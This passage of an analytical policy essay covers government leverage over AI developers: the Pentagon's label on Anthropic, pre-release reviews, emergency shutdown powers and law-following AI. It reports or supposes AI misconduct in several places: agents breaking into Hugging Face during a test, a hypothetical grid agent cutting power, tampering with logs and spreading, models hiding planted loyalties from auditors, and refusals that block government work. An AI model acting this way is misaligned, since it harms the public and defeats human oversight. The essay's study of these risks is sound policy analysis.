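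Anthropic did not agree. By Friday, according to Lawfare, a site on national security law, the administration had apparently dropped that threat and opted for a government-wide ban and a "supply chain risk" label. The label lets the Pentagon exclude a company's products from Pentagon systems and from what Pentagon contractors deliver. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day later, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). On 3 March Hegseth formally applied the label under two laws, and Anthropic sued.

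The government argues that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should decide which operations the armed forces carry out. It also worries about reliability, because people could die if a model refused a request in the middle of a battle. It told the court that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use.

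Anthropic replies that the government is punishing it for its views and denied it a fair process. Its restriction on weapons is also partly about reliability. Raul, who signed a brief supporting the company, writes in *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* (2026) that Anthropic apparently has no objection in principle to autonomous weapons but does not think its models are ready to make lethal decisions alone. Rozenshtein, who is less committed to either side, finds it hard to see how a product could be both a security risk and so essential that the government must compel its maker to supply it.

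In August a federal district court in California ruled against the designation under one of the two laws. It read that law as requiring a bad motive and found Anthropic had none. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. The majority said the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

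The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the difference. The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and it settled doubts about the law's meaning in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It held that the 2018 law does not require hostile intent, so a supplier can be a risk simply because its product might not work when the military needs it. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 law required the same kind of malice as the other law.

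The two rulings therefore conflict less than they seem to. The appeals court did not dispute the California court's reading of the other law or its finding about Anthropic's motives. But one valid designation is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, so Anthropic's August win has had little effect there.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also says in its petition that the secretary, Pete Hegseth, skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Seventeen former national security officials supported the company a week later. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced the decision four days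 before he made the formal determination, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands unless the full court sets it aside.

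Competition between developers weakens each one's position against the government. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic but did not get Claude without the restrictions. It could do without Claude partly because other developers accepted its terms. If each developer has a 70 percent chance of refusing some demand, a government that depends on a single developer has a 30 percent chance of getting what it wants. With five developers deciding independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 percent. Real developers also know that a rival will take any contract they turn down, which makes refusing less attractive.

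Whether a developer should be able to refuse is a separate question. Nobody elected Anthropic, and a company that can veto lawful military operations has a kind of power that democracies normally reserve for public officials. But many limits on executive power have always depended on people refusing to do what a leader wanted. Rozenshtein and Raul both think Congress should set the rules for military AI, so that they don't depend on a company's contract or a defence secretary's memo.

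### The June 2026 order and the unpublished framework

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company called it too dangerous to release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The Trump administration had come into office opposed to regulating AI, but in May it signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that let a Commerce Department centre test their models before release. It had also renegotiated older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

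On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs officials to design a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence. The access period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

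Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the version of Mythos meant for the public. In practice the controls made the models unavailable to everyone. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company said it did not want this to become the "long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6. Anthropic now sells a later version of Fable to the public.

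The White House finished its framework for these reviews around the start of August but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the large companies invited to a White House meeting agreed to the framework and that smaller developers were unhappy.

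Most of what outsiders know comes from people at those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the main points:

- the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either
- it excludes open models and says that nothing in it restricts them after release
- during the 30 days, secure facilities hold the model and logs record who uses it
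- officials from several agencies conduct the review

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework's text was still unpublished on 10 September. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found the same a month later.

Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that calls the arrangement de facto licensing. It argues that no single step creates a licence, but that after the export controls on Anthropic, no developer could treat a government request as optional. It warns that a president could secretly give one party early access to a model before an election, or hold back a competitor of a company he had invested in. It offers no evidence that either has happened. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries similarly about any review before release, because an administration that can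 keep a company from earning revenue can demand concessions, including over what a model may output.

The order's defenders can point to its explicit ban on mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) even identifies a risk that the scheme is too weak, because developers could decline to take part. The Center for American Progress also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The clearest test would be a company ignoring a request and releasing its model anyway, but OpenAI chose not to do this.

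For now, "de facto licensing" fairly describes what happened in June and July, but whether it describes a lasting system is less clear. In one respect the arrangement gives officials more discretion than a real licence would, because a real licence has a published standard that a company can read, and the company can sue if officials misapply it. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, called the arrangement "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. None of these steps needed a declared emergency. Using older laws against a new threat also fits Posner and Vermeule's account of a crisis.

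The administration has pressed developers but also relied on them. In late September the largest AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump, who said they would be "policing each other". Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, observes that OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals to build a data centre than to release a model. The accord commits its signatories to bring in outside experts who can raise the alarm. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a review by independent board members by 31 January, though the companies will choose the auditors.

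### What developers know first

The government's review depends on developers sharing their models. In August, officials encouraged companies to share them as close as possible to public release rather than at an early stage, according to Axios. The 30-day period before release never begins for a model that a company doesn't plan to release.

In November 2026, the Axios report *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* described models inside both companies that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to control in internal tests. Some employees are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That could protect the public from a dangerous system, but it would also leave the companies with capabilities that nobody else has.

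The gap could widen if AI speeds up AI research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence.

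Suppose a developer uses each new model internally for six months before releasing it, and the government sees it only in the last 30 days. Officials are then always about five months behind. In another November report, METR found that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, by a rough estimate, the developer's newest model could handle tasks about 2.6 times as long as any model the government had examined could.

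Governments can close part of this gap by hiring people who understand the technology. Khan said the administration had not done so because it had dismissed the risks, and Sanger calls the Commerce Department's testing unit a bit player in current debates. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum directing agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. If agencies comply, officials will learn more about what the models can do, but only about models that developers share.

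Knowing something first does not give a developer control of the country. A developer needs chips, electricity and planning permission, and the government can interfere with all of them. Its employees can resign or talk to reporters, as some evidently did for the November article. Rivals, including the makers of open-weight models, are often only months behind, so a capability may not stay secret or exclusive for long. Open-weight models also weaken the government's position, since the framework does not cover them and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

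These limits hold only while several developers have similarly capable systems. If AI-driven research let one company pull far ahead, the government could not get a comparable system elsewhere. In the earlier example, its chance of finding a willing supplier would fall from 83 percent back to 30 percent. The dominant developer would be much better able to refuse the government or set its own conditions.

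Governments and companies can sometimes gain power together. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, cultivated a close relationship with Trump. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. When Huang resigned amid a scandal in November 2026, Trump and his vice president pressed Nvidia's directors until they reinstated him. Nvidia is not mainly a model developer, but a president and the head of an AI company could help each other in the same way. Congress would then lose influence to both of them. It may try to regain some after January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. They plan to investigate Nvidia and the administration's chip exports.

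### China's companies and the party

China's government has more control over its AI developers than the American government has over its own. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. Their models' output must reflect "core socialist values". These published rules give China's government a veto over releases, whereas American officials improvised one for a few releases in the summer of 2026.

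Officials also exert control through Communist Party committees inside large companies and through "golden shares", small state-held stakes with special rights, in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. A 2017 law requires every organisation to support intelligence work. Executives also have the example of Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, who publicly criticised financial regulators in October 2020. Within days the authorities halted a share sale by his company Ant Group that would have raised about $37 billion. They fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion the following April, and Ma largely disappeared from public life.

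Even so, the government needs these companies. Private firms built most of China's leading models, and the best known of these firms, DeepSeek, grew out of a hedge fund. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a televised meeting with entrepreneurs. The race seems to have improved the companies' standing with the party, but only the party decides how long that lasts.

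Chinese firms can also bargain with regulators over the details of rules. A draft of the 2023 rules would have made firms guarantee that their training data was accurate. After companies and scholars objected, regulators asked only for effective measures to improve its accuracy, and exempted systems that are not offered to the public. A Chinese developer, much like an American one, may therefore be able to use a strong model internally before any regulator has assessed it, though Party members inside the company might tell officials about it.

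Chinese AI firms lack a way to refuse government orders openly. The Pentagon lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies, but that is an American judgment and doesn't show what either would do if it disliked an order. A Chinese company that objected to military use of its models would be unlikely to win a ruling like the one Anthropic won in August, because Chinese law bars courts from hearing lawsuits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. So regime type matters here, mainly because an American developer can fight its government in public and stay in business.

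### One national project

Even with this much control, the Chinese government has not merged the country's AI developers, and several compete fiercely. Some Americans think their government should go further than China's. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people in every domain. Earlier that year, in *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted that the government would end up running such a project because no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence.

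One argument for a merger is that it would let the leading country slow down. Suppose two American developers are ahead of their best Chinese competitor, one by 12 weeks and the other by 10. The leader can spend only two weeks on extra safety tests before its American rival catches up. If they merged, they could spend up to 12 weeks without losing first place. A single project could also pool scarce chips and guard its models against theft more strictly than companies that are trying to sell them. Elected officials would also be in charge of a technology that shareholders and founders now largely control.

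That last point assumes the officials would themselves face effective constraints. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought in 2024, doubted that the West should have just one AI project, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. Merging projects into one would create the exclusive access that Forethought later listed among the risk factors for a coup. The government would no longer need to find a willing supplier, staff who objected could not take their skills to a rival, and nobody outside the project would have a comparable model to check its claims against.

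A project might also fail to gain time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that other countries would notice such a huge programme and might sabotage it or start their own. A government that feared this could use its 12-week lead to go faster. The case for merging is therefore strongest if the people in charge want to slow down and can show rivals that they are doing so, which nobody can know when the project is set up.

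In the United States, the president would probably command it. The Defense Department has the money, the Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the June order already lets the NSA director decide which models need special treatment. The president can dismiss the heads of all three. Congress could instead create a commission whose members serve fixed terms, as it did for atomic energy in 1946, but since 2020 the Supreme Court has made it easier for presidents to remove the heads of independent agencies. Congress would still control public funds, but that control matters less if companies keep paying for most of the work.

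A government might also have formal command of an AI project without actually controlling it. It would need the developers' executives and engineers to run the project, at least at first, and a president could not easily tell whether they had trained a model as he ordered. As AI took over more of the research, fewer people would be able to check how models were trained. Control could then pass to whoever instructed the AI systems doing the research, whether that person worked for the president or for a company.

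Who writes the project's rules would therefore depend largely on how it began. If Congress created it by statute, legislators could decide in advance who may give those instructions and who must approve them. If a president assembled it in a crisis through contracts and private agreements with a few chief executives, the president and those executives would write the rules themselves.

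## Rules proposed for an AI emergency

A crisis that begins with an AI system already in use may leave no time to write rules. If the system is shutting down power stations, someone may have to stop it within hours, but powers strong enough to do that can stay in force long after the danger has passed.

The US government's June 2026 order against Anthropic shows how fast such a power can work. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and the company took Fable and Mythos offline within hours. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the department probably relied on export rules that let it require a licence by letter, without public comment. The government believed that a way around Fable's safeguards could turn it into a cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the workaround was narrow and revealed only minor problems. The department lifted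 the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic never challenged them in court, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The controls lasted only 18 days, but the department that imposed them also decided whether the danger was real and when it was over.

### Who can declare one

On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. The speech changed no law because only the president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act, as Gioino explains in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026). Sanders wants Congress to pass a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator sets safety rules. The bill has not advanced since it went to a Senate committee in September, but he plans to bring it back in January.

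A presidential declaration would not achieve what Sanders wants either. It only activates powers that Congress has attached to emergencies in other laws, and few of these fit AI. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers only threats that come largely from abroad, so an American model that went wrong in an American data centre would probably not qualify. The Communications Act lets a president, only during a war or the threat of one, close wire communication facilities, which might include a data centre's internet connection. The June order needed no declaration, so stricter rules for declaring emergencies would not have affected it.

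The president also disagrees with Sanders about the danger. MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’* reports that in September Trump said AI needed no guardrails beyond a strong and smart president. If one person decides whether an emergency exists, that person can ignore a real danger as easily as invent one.

The evidence Bernie Sanders offered shows how hard it can be to tell whether AI has caused an emergency. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* lists some of this evidence, including disruptions to air travel, banking and email, and a break-in to Australia's healthcare system by an OpenAI agent. According to HeadTopics' *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, the director of national intelligence had investigated recent outages and concluded that they were neither a cyberattack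 nor a coordinated operation by another state. That finding does not rule out an accidental failure of an AI system, and it comes from an official who works for the president.

### Frazier's four limits

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier wants to settle such questions in advance. In an October 2026 article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he wrote mainly about state governors. Many state laws treat any "man-made" event that threatens life or property as a disaster, and then let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer property. Frazier proposes four limits:

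- A governor may act only on objective, verifiable findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company whose system was involved. Public anxiety or a developer's own warning would not be enough.
- The declaration lapses unless the legislature approves it within a short window, such as 14 days.
- It then lasts for a fixed period, and each renewal needs a new vote and new evidence.
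- The law lists the powers available in an AI emergency and leaves out the most sweeping ones, such as taking property or suspending unrelated laws.

The vote and the time limit resemble Ackerman's escalator, but the majority needed for renewal does not rise each time, so a governor with a loyal legislature could keep obtaining renewals. The requirement for new evidence is meant to make that harder.

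A hypothetical incident shows how the limits would work together. A state has adopted Frazier's limits, with a 14-day window and 30-day terms. An AI agent that balances the state's electricity supply then begins disconnecting substations, and two million people lose power.

| Day | What happens | What the governor can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The blackout begins, and nobody knows why | Open shelters and call out the National Guard under ordinary disaster law |
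| 1 | An independent body finds from the logs that the agent sent the commands. Four other utilities use the same agent | Declare an AI emergency and order all five utilities to disconnect it |
| 3 | Power returns. The governor wants to take over the developer's local data centre | Ask the legislature for a new law, because taking property is not on the list |
| 15 | The 14-day window closes. The legislature approves a 30-day term while engineers look for the fault | Keep the agent disconnected |
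| 45 | Engineers have fixed the fault, and the independent body has no new evidence of danger | Let the emergency expire |

The finding on day 1 is the least realistic step. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, the Spanish government took about seven weeks to publish its account of the causes. An investigator can establish much faster that an agent sent certain commands, but only if the utility kept good logs and the agent did not tamper with them.

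Waiting could let a rogue agent spread from one utility to others. If the number it controlled doubled every six hours, it would go from one to 16 in a day and 256 in two. Frazier replies that none of his limits would stop a governor from responding in the first hours. That is clearly true of providing shelters and generators, but less clearly true of ordering the AI disconnected, because he also wants findings before a governor uses emergency powers. A state could let the governor disconnect a suspect system for 48 hours without a finding. The order would then lapse unless the technical body confirmed the suspicion.

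Officials can also use an independent finding to justify something it was never meant to support. *The President and the Power Grid* recounts how the Energy Department used an emergency power in 2025 to keep the Campbell power plant in Michigan open, although state and federal regulators had already decided that the grid did not need it. The department cited a report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, a grid standards body, which projected an "elevated risk" of shortages in the region under certain conditions. The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026) objects that such reports help states and grid operators plan but cannot show whether a particular plant is needed. A law on AI emergencies would therefore have to require the technical body to answer a specific question, such as whether a particular AI system caused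 a failure and could do so again.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the secretary of homeland security order a large developer to restrict or shut down a model. The secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but no independent body would have to confirm the danger.

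Some of the bill's triggers are more precise than Frazier's. One is unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The "loss of control" trigger is less precise. It covers a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which could describe many ordinary mistakes by AI agents. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion still applies once an agent has escaped the test.

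A developer could ask the secretary within 48 hours to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused, and the developer could go to the D.C. Circuit appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The secretary would have to report to Congress, but Congress would not vote on the order, and the bill sets no end date for it. The order is supposed to be proportionate, but the list of possible measures is open-ended.

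Shutting down a model can do harm too. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, argues that the June order hurt cyber defenders. Compulsory shutdown controls could also become new weaknesses for attackers to exploit, according to an opinion article in CyberScoop. A shutdown order could not recall open-weight models. In October, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complained in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers had still not made clear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off or when it would be justified.

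### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

Limits on a governor or president mean little if AI systems will carry out illegal orders. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, point out that human officials may refuse such orders because the law protects them from dismissal for refusing, a later administration could prosecute them for obeying, and they have consciences. Officials also leak, which is how the public learned about the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. An AI system has no such reasons to resist unless someone builds them in.

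"Law-following AI" is a proposal to train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, even from the officials they work for. In the invented blackout, such a system would refuse to help the governor seize the data centre on day 3. O'Keefe and colleagues also raise, as research questions, whether government AI could comply automatically with court orders or report abuses to Congress.

An AI system designed to follow the law could still help with an illegal plan if it is given only a small part of it. For example, finding a weakness in a computer network is the first step in both repairing the network and attacking it. Forethought therefore recommends keeping logs and reviewing them for patterns that don't show up in any single request. An enemy might also exploit the legal limits by tricking a military system into treating a lawful order as illegal.

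For armed systems, Forethought suggests further rules that depend less on legal judgment. No one person should command enough of them to stage a coup. Each human officer could control a small group, or large groups could act only after several people approve. A stricter rule would forbid autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could deal with an insurrection. Forethought also wants a remote off switch that does not depend on the AI's judgment, though anyone who captured the switch could disarm the country.

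### Audits, suppliers and shared access

Auditors would look for hidden loyalties. In an experiment that Forethought describes, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. The team that could only question the model failed, while those that could see its training data succeeded. The experiment is a good argument for giving auditors deep access, but a developer with much better AI than its auditors might hide a loyalty more skilfully. If the auditors relied on that developer's AI for the audit, the AI could also hide the loyalty from them.

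Developers can also make hidden loyalties harder to insert. Forethought suggests dividing the training work between teams and having several people review the code. A digital fingerprint of the finished model would reveal later tampering, but not a loyalty already in the model.

Buying military AI from several suppliers would limit the damage if one of them were disloyal. If each of three independent suppliers had a 2 percent chance of selling compromised systems, the chance that all three did so would be only 0.0008 percent. But the chance that at least one did would rise to almost 6 percent, so the arrangement helps only if the uncompromised systems can stop the compromised ones. If all three suppliers used the same AI to design their products, a single hidden loyalty could compromise all their systems, and the chance of that would return to about 2 percent.

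Sharing strong models would keep a president or chief executive from having an adviser much better than anyone else's. Forethought varies the degree of sharing with the danger:

- advice on strategy should normally be available to the public, or at least to all political parties
- hacking tools should go first to people who protect critical systems
- weapons research should stay restricted, but several government bodies should oversee it

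Each additional user might misuse or leak a capability. Legislators with access to a model may also lack the computing power to use it on the same scale as the executive. And an emergency gives officials a plausible reason to cut off access just when others most need to check what the government is doing.

### Who decides what is lawful

An AI system that refuses unlawful orders needs a standard for what the law requires, and whoever trains the system chooses that standard. If the developer sets it, a private company gains a veto over the government. If the system follows the Justice Department's legal opinions, it relies on people the president appoints. Waiting for a court would avoid both problems but could take months.

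Narrow rules reduce this difficulty but do not remove it. When Yoon declared martial law in South Korea, an AI system with a fixed rule against keeping legislators out of their chamber could have followed it without deciding whether the declaration was valid. But such a rule needs an exception for a fire or a bomb threat, and a plotter could falsely claim one. Requiring the speaker's consent to close the building would make that harder but would cause some delay.

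### Vetoes and new readings of old laws

Rozenshtein suggests that Congress limit emergency declarations to 30 or 60 days unless renewed, and require the executive to get congressional approval before using highly capable AI. He would also create an inspector general for AI with technical staff and access to classified systems. He says he is more confident in his diagnosis than in these remedies. A president can veto limits on presidential power, read them narrowly or classify the evidence that officials broke them, and inspectors general may grow too close to the agencies they inspect.

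Trump promised before the midterm elections to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. In January, Democrats will not have the two-thirds majority in both chambers needed to override a veto, so any new limit would need either his signature or many Republican votes. Forethought argues that even powerful leaders have reason to accept strong safeguards when nobody knows who might be in a position to seize power. Congress could apply that reasoning by having new limits take effect in January 2029, when the next presidential term starts, but they would not bind the current president.

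The June order shows that a president can also claim a new power under an old law. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export controls. Those controls had not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January the House had passed a bill to extend them to such use. The administration apparently used a power that Congress was still deciding whether to grant. A closed list in a new AI law would not prevent this unless the law also barred officials from using older laws for the same purpose.

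### Europe, Britain, India and China

Governments elsewhere would also rely mostly on laws written for other dangers. The European Union comes closest to having an emergency power specific to AI. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model if an evaluation raises serious concern about a risk across the Union. This power is more like a product safety recall than a declaration of emergency, and the Act excludes military and national security uses.

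The AI Act also has an emergency rule for governments that use AI. Where national law permits live facial recognition in public, police normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority first. In an urgent case they may start without it but must apply within 24 hours. If they are refused, they must stop at once and delete the data. The rule covers only one technology, but it lets police act quickly while leaving a judge or independent authority to decide whether the use was justified.

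Britain, India and China have broader powers that they could use against an AI system or the networks it depends on.

| Law or proposal | Who acts | Who reviews the decision | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frazier's proposal | A governor, after an independent finding | The legislature, for example within 14 days | A fixed term, renewable by vote |
| AI Kill Switch Act (not yet law) | The secretary of homeland security | A court, if the developer sues | None |
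| Britain's Civil Contingencies Act | Ministers | Both houses of Parliament, within 7 days | 30 days, but ministers can make new regulations |
| India's telecom suspension rules | Senior officials | A committee of officials, within 5 days | 15 days per order |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Authorities with the State Council's approval | No independent body | "Temporary", with no fixed end |

Britain's law would meet Frazier's demand for a quick vote, and it already covers disruption to energy supplies and communications. But ministers decide whether an emergency exists, and they can confiscate property.

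India's time limit has the same loophole as Ecuador's. During ethnic violence in the state of Manipur in 2023, the authorities used a series of short orders to keep mobile internet off for most of the period from May to December.

China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, lists AI among the risks officials must prepare for. The government can also cut network connections in a region to protect security or public order. It did this in Xinjiang for about ten months after riots in July 2009, before the current Cybersecurity Law existed.

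Few of these powers help a country that depends on a model running on another country's servers. European users lost Fable and Mythos in June because of an order from Washington, and no European emergency law could have restored their access. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis argues that Europeans should not see the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against allies.
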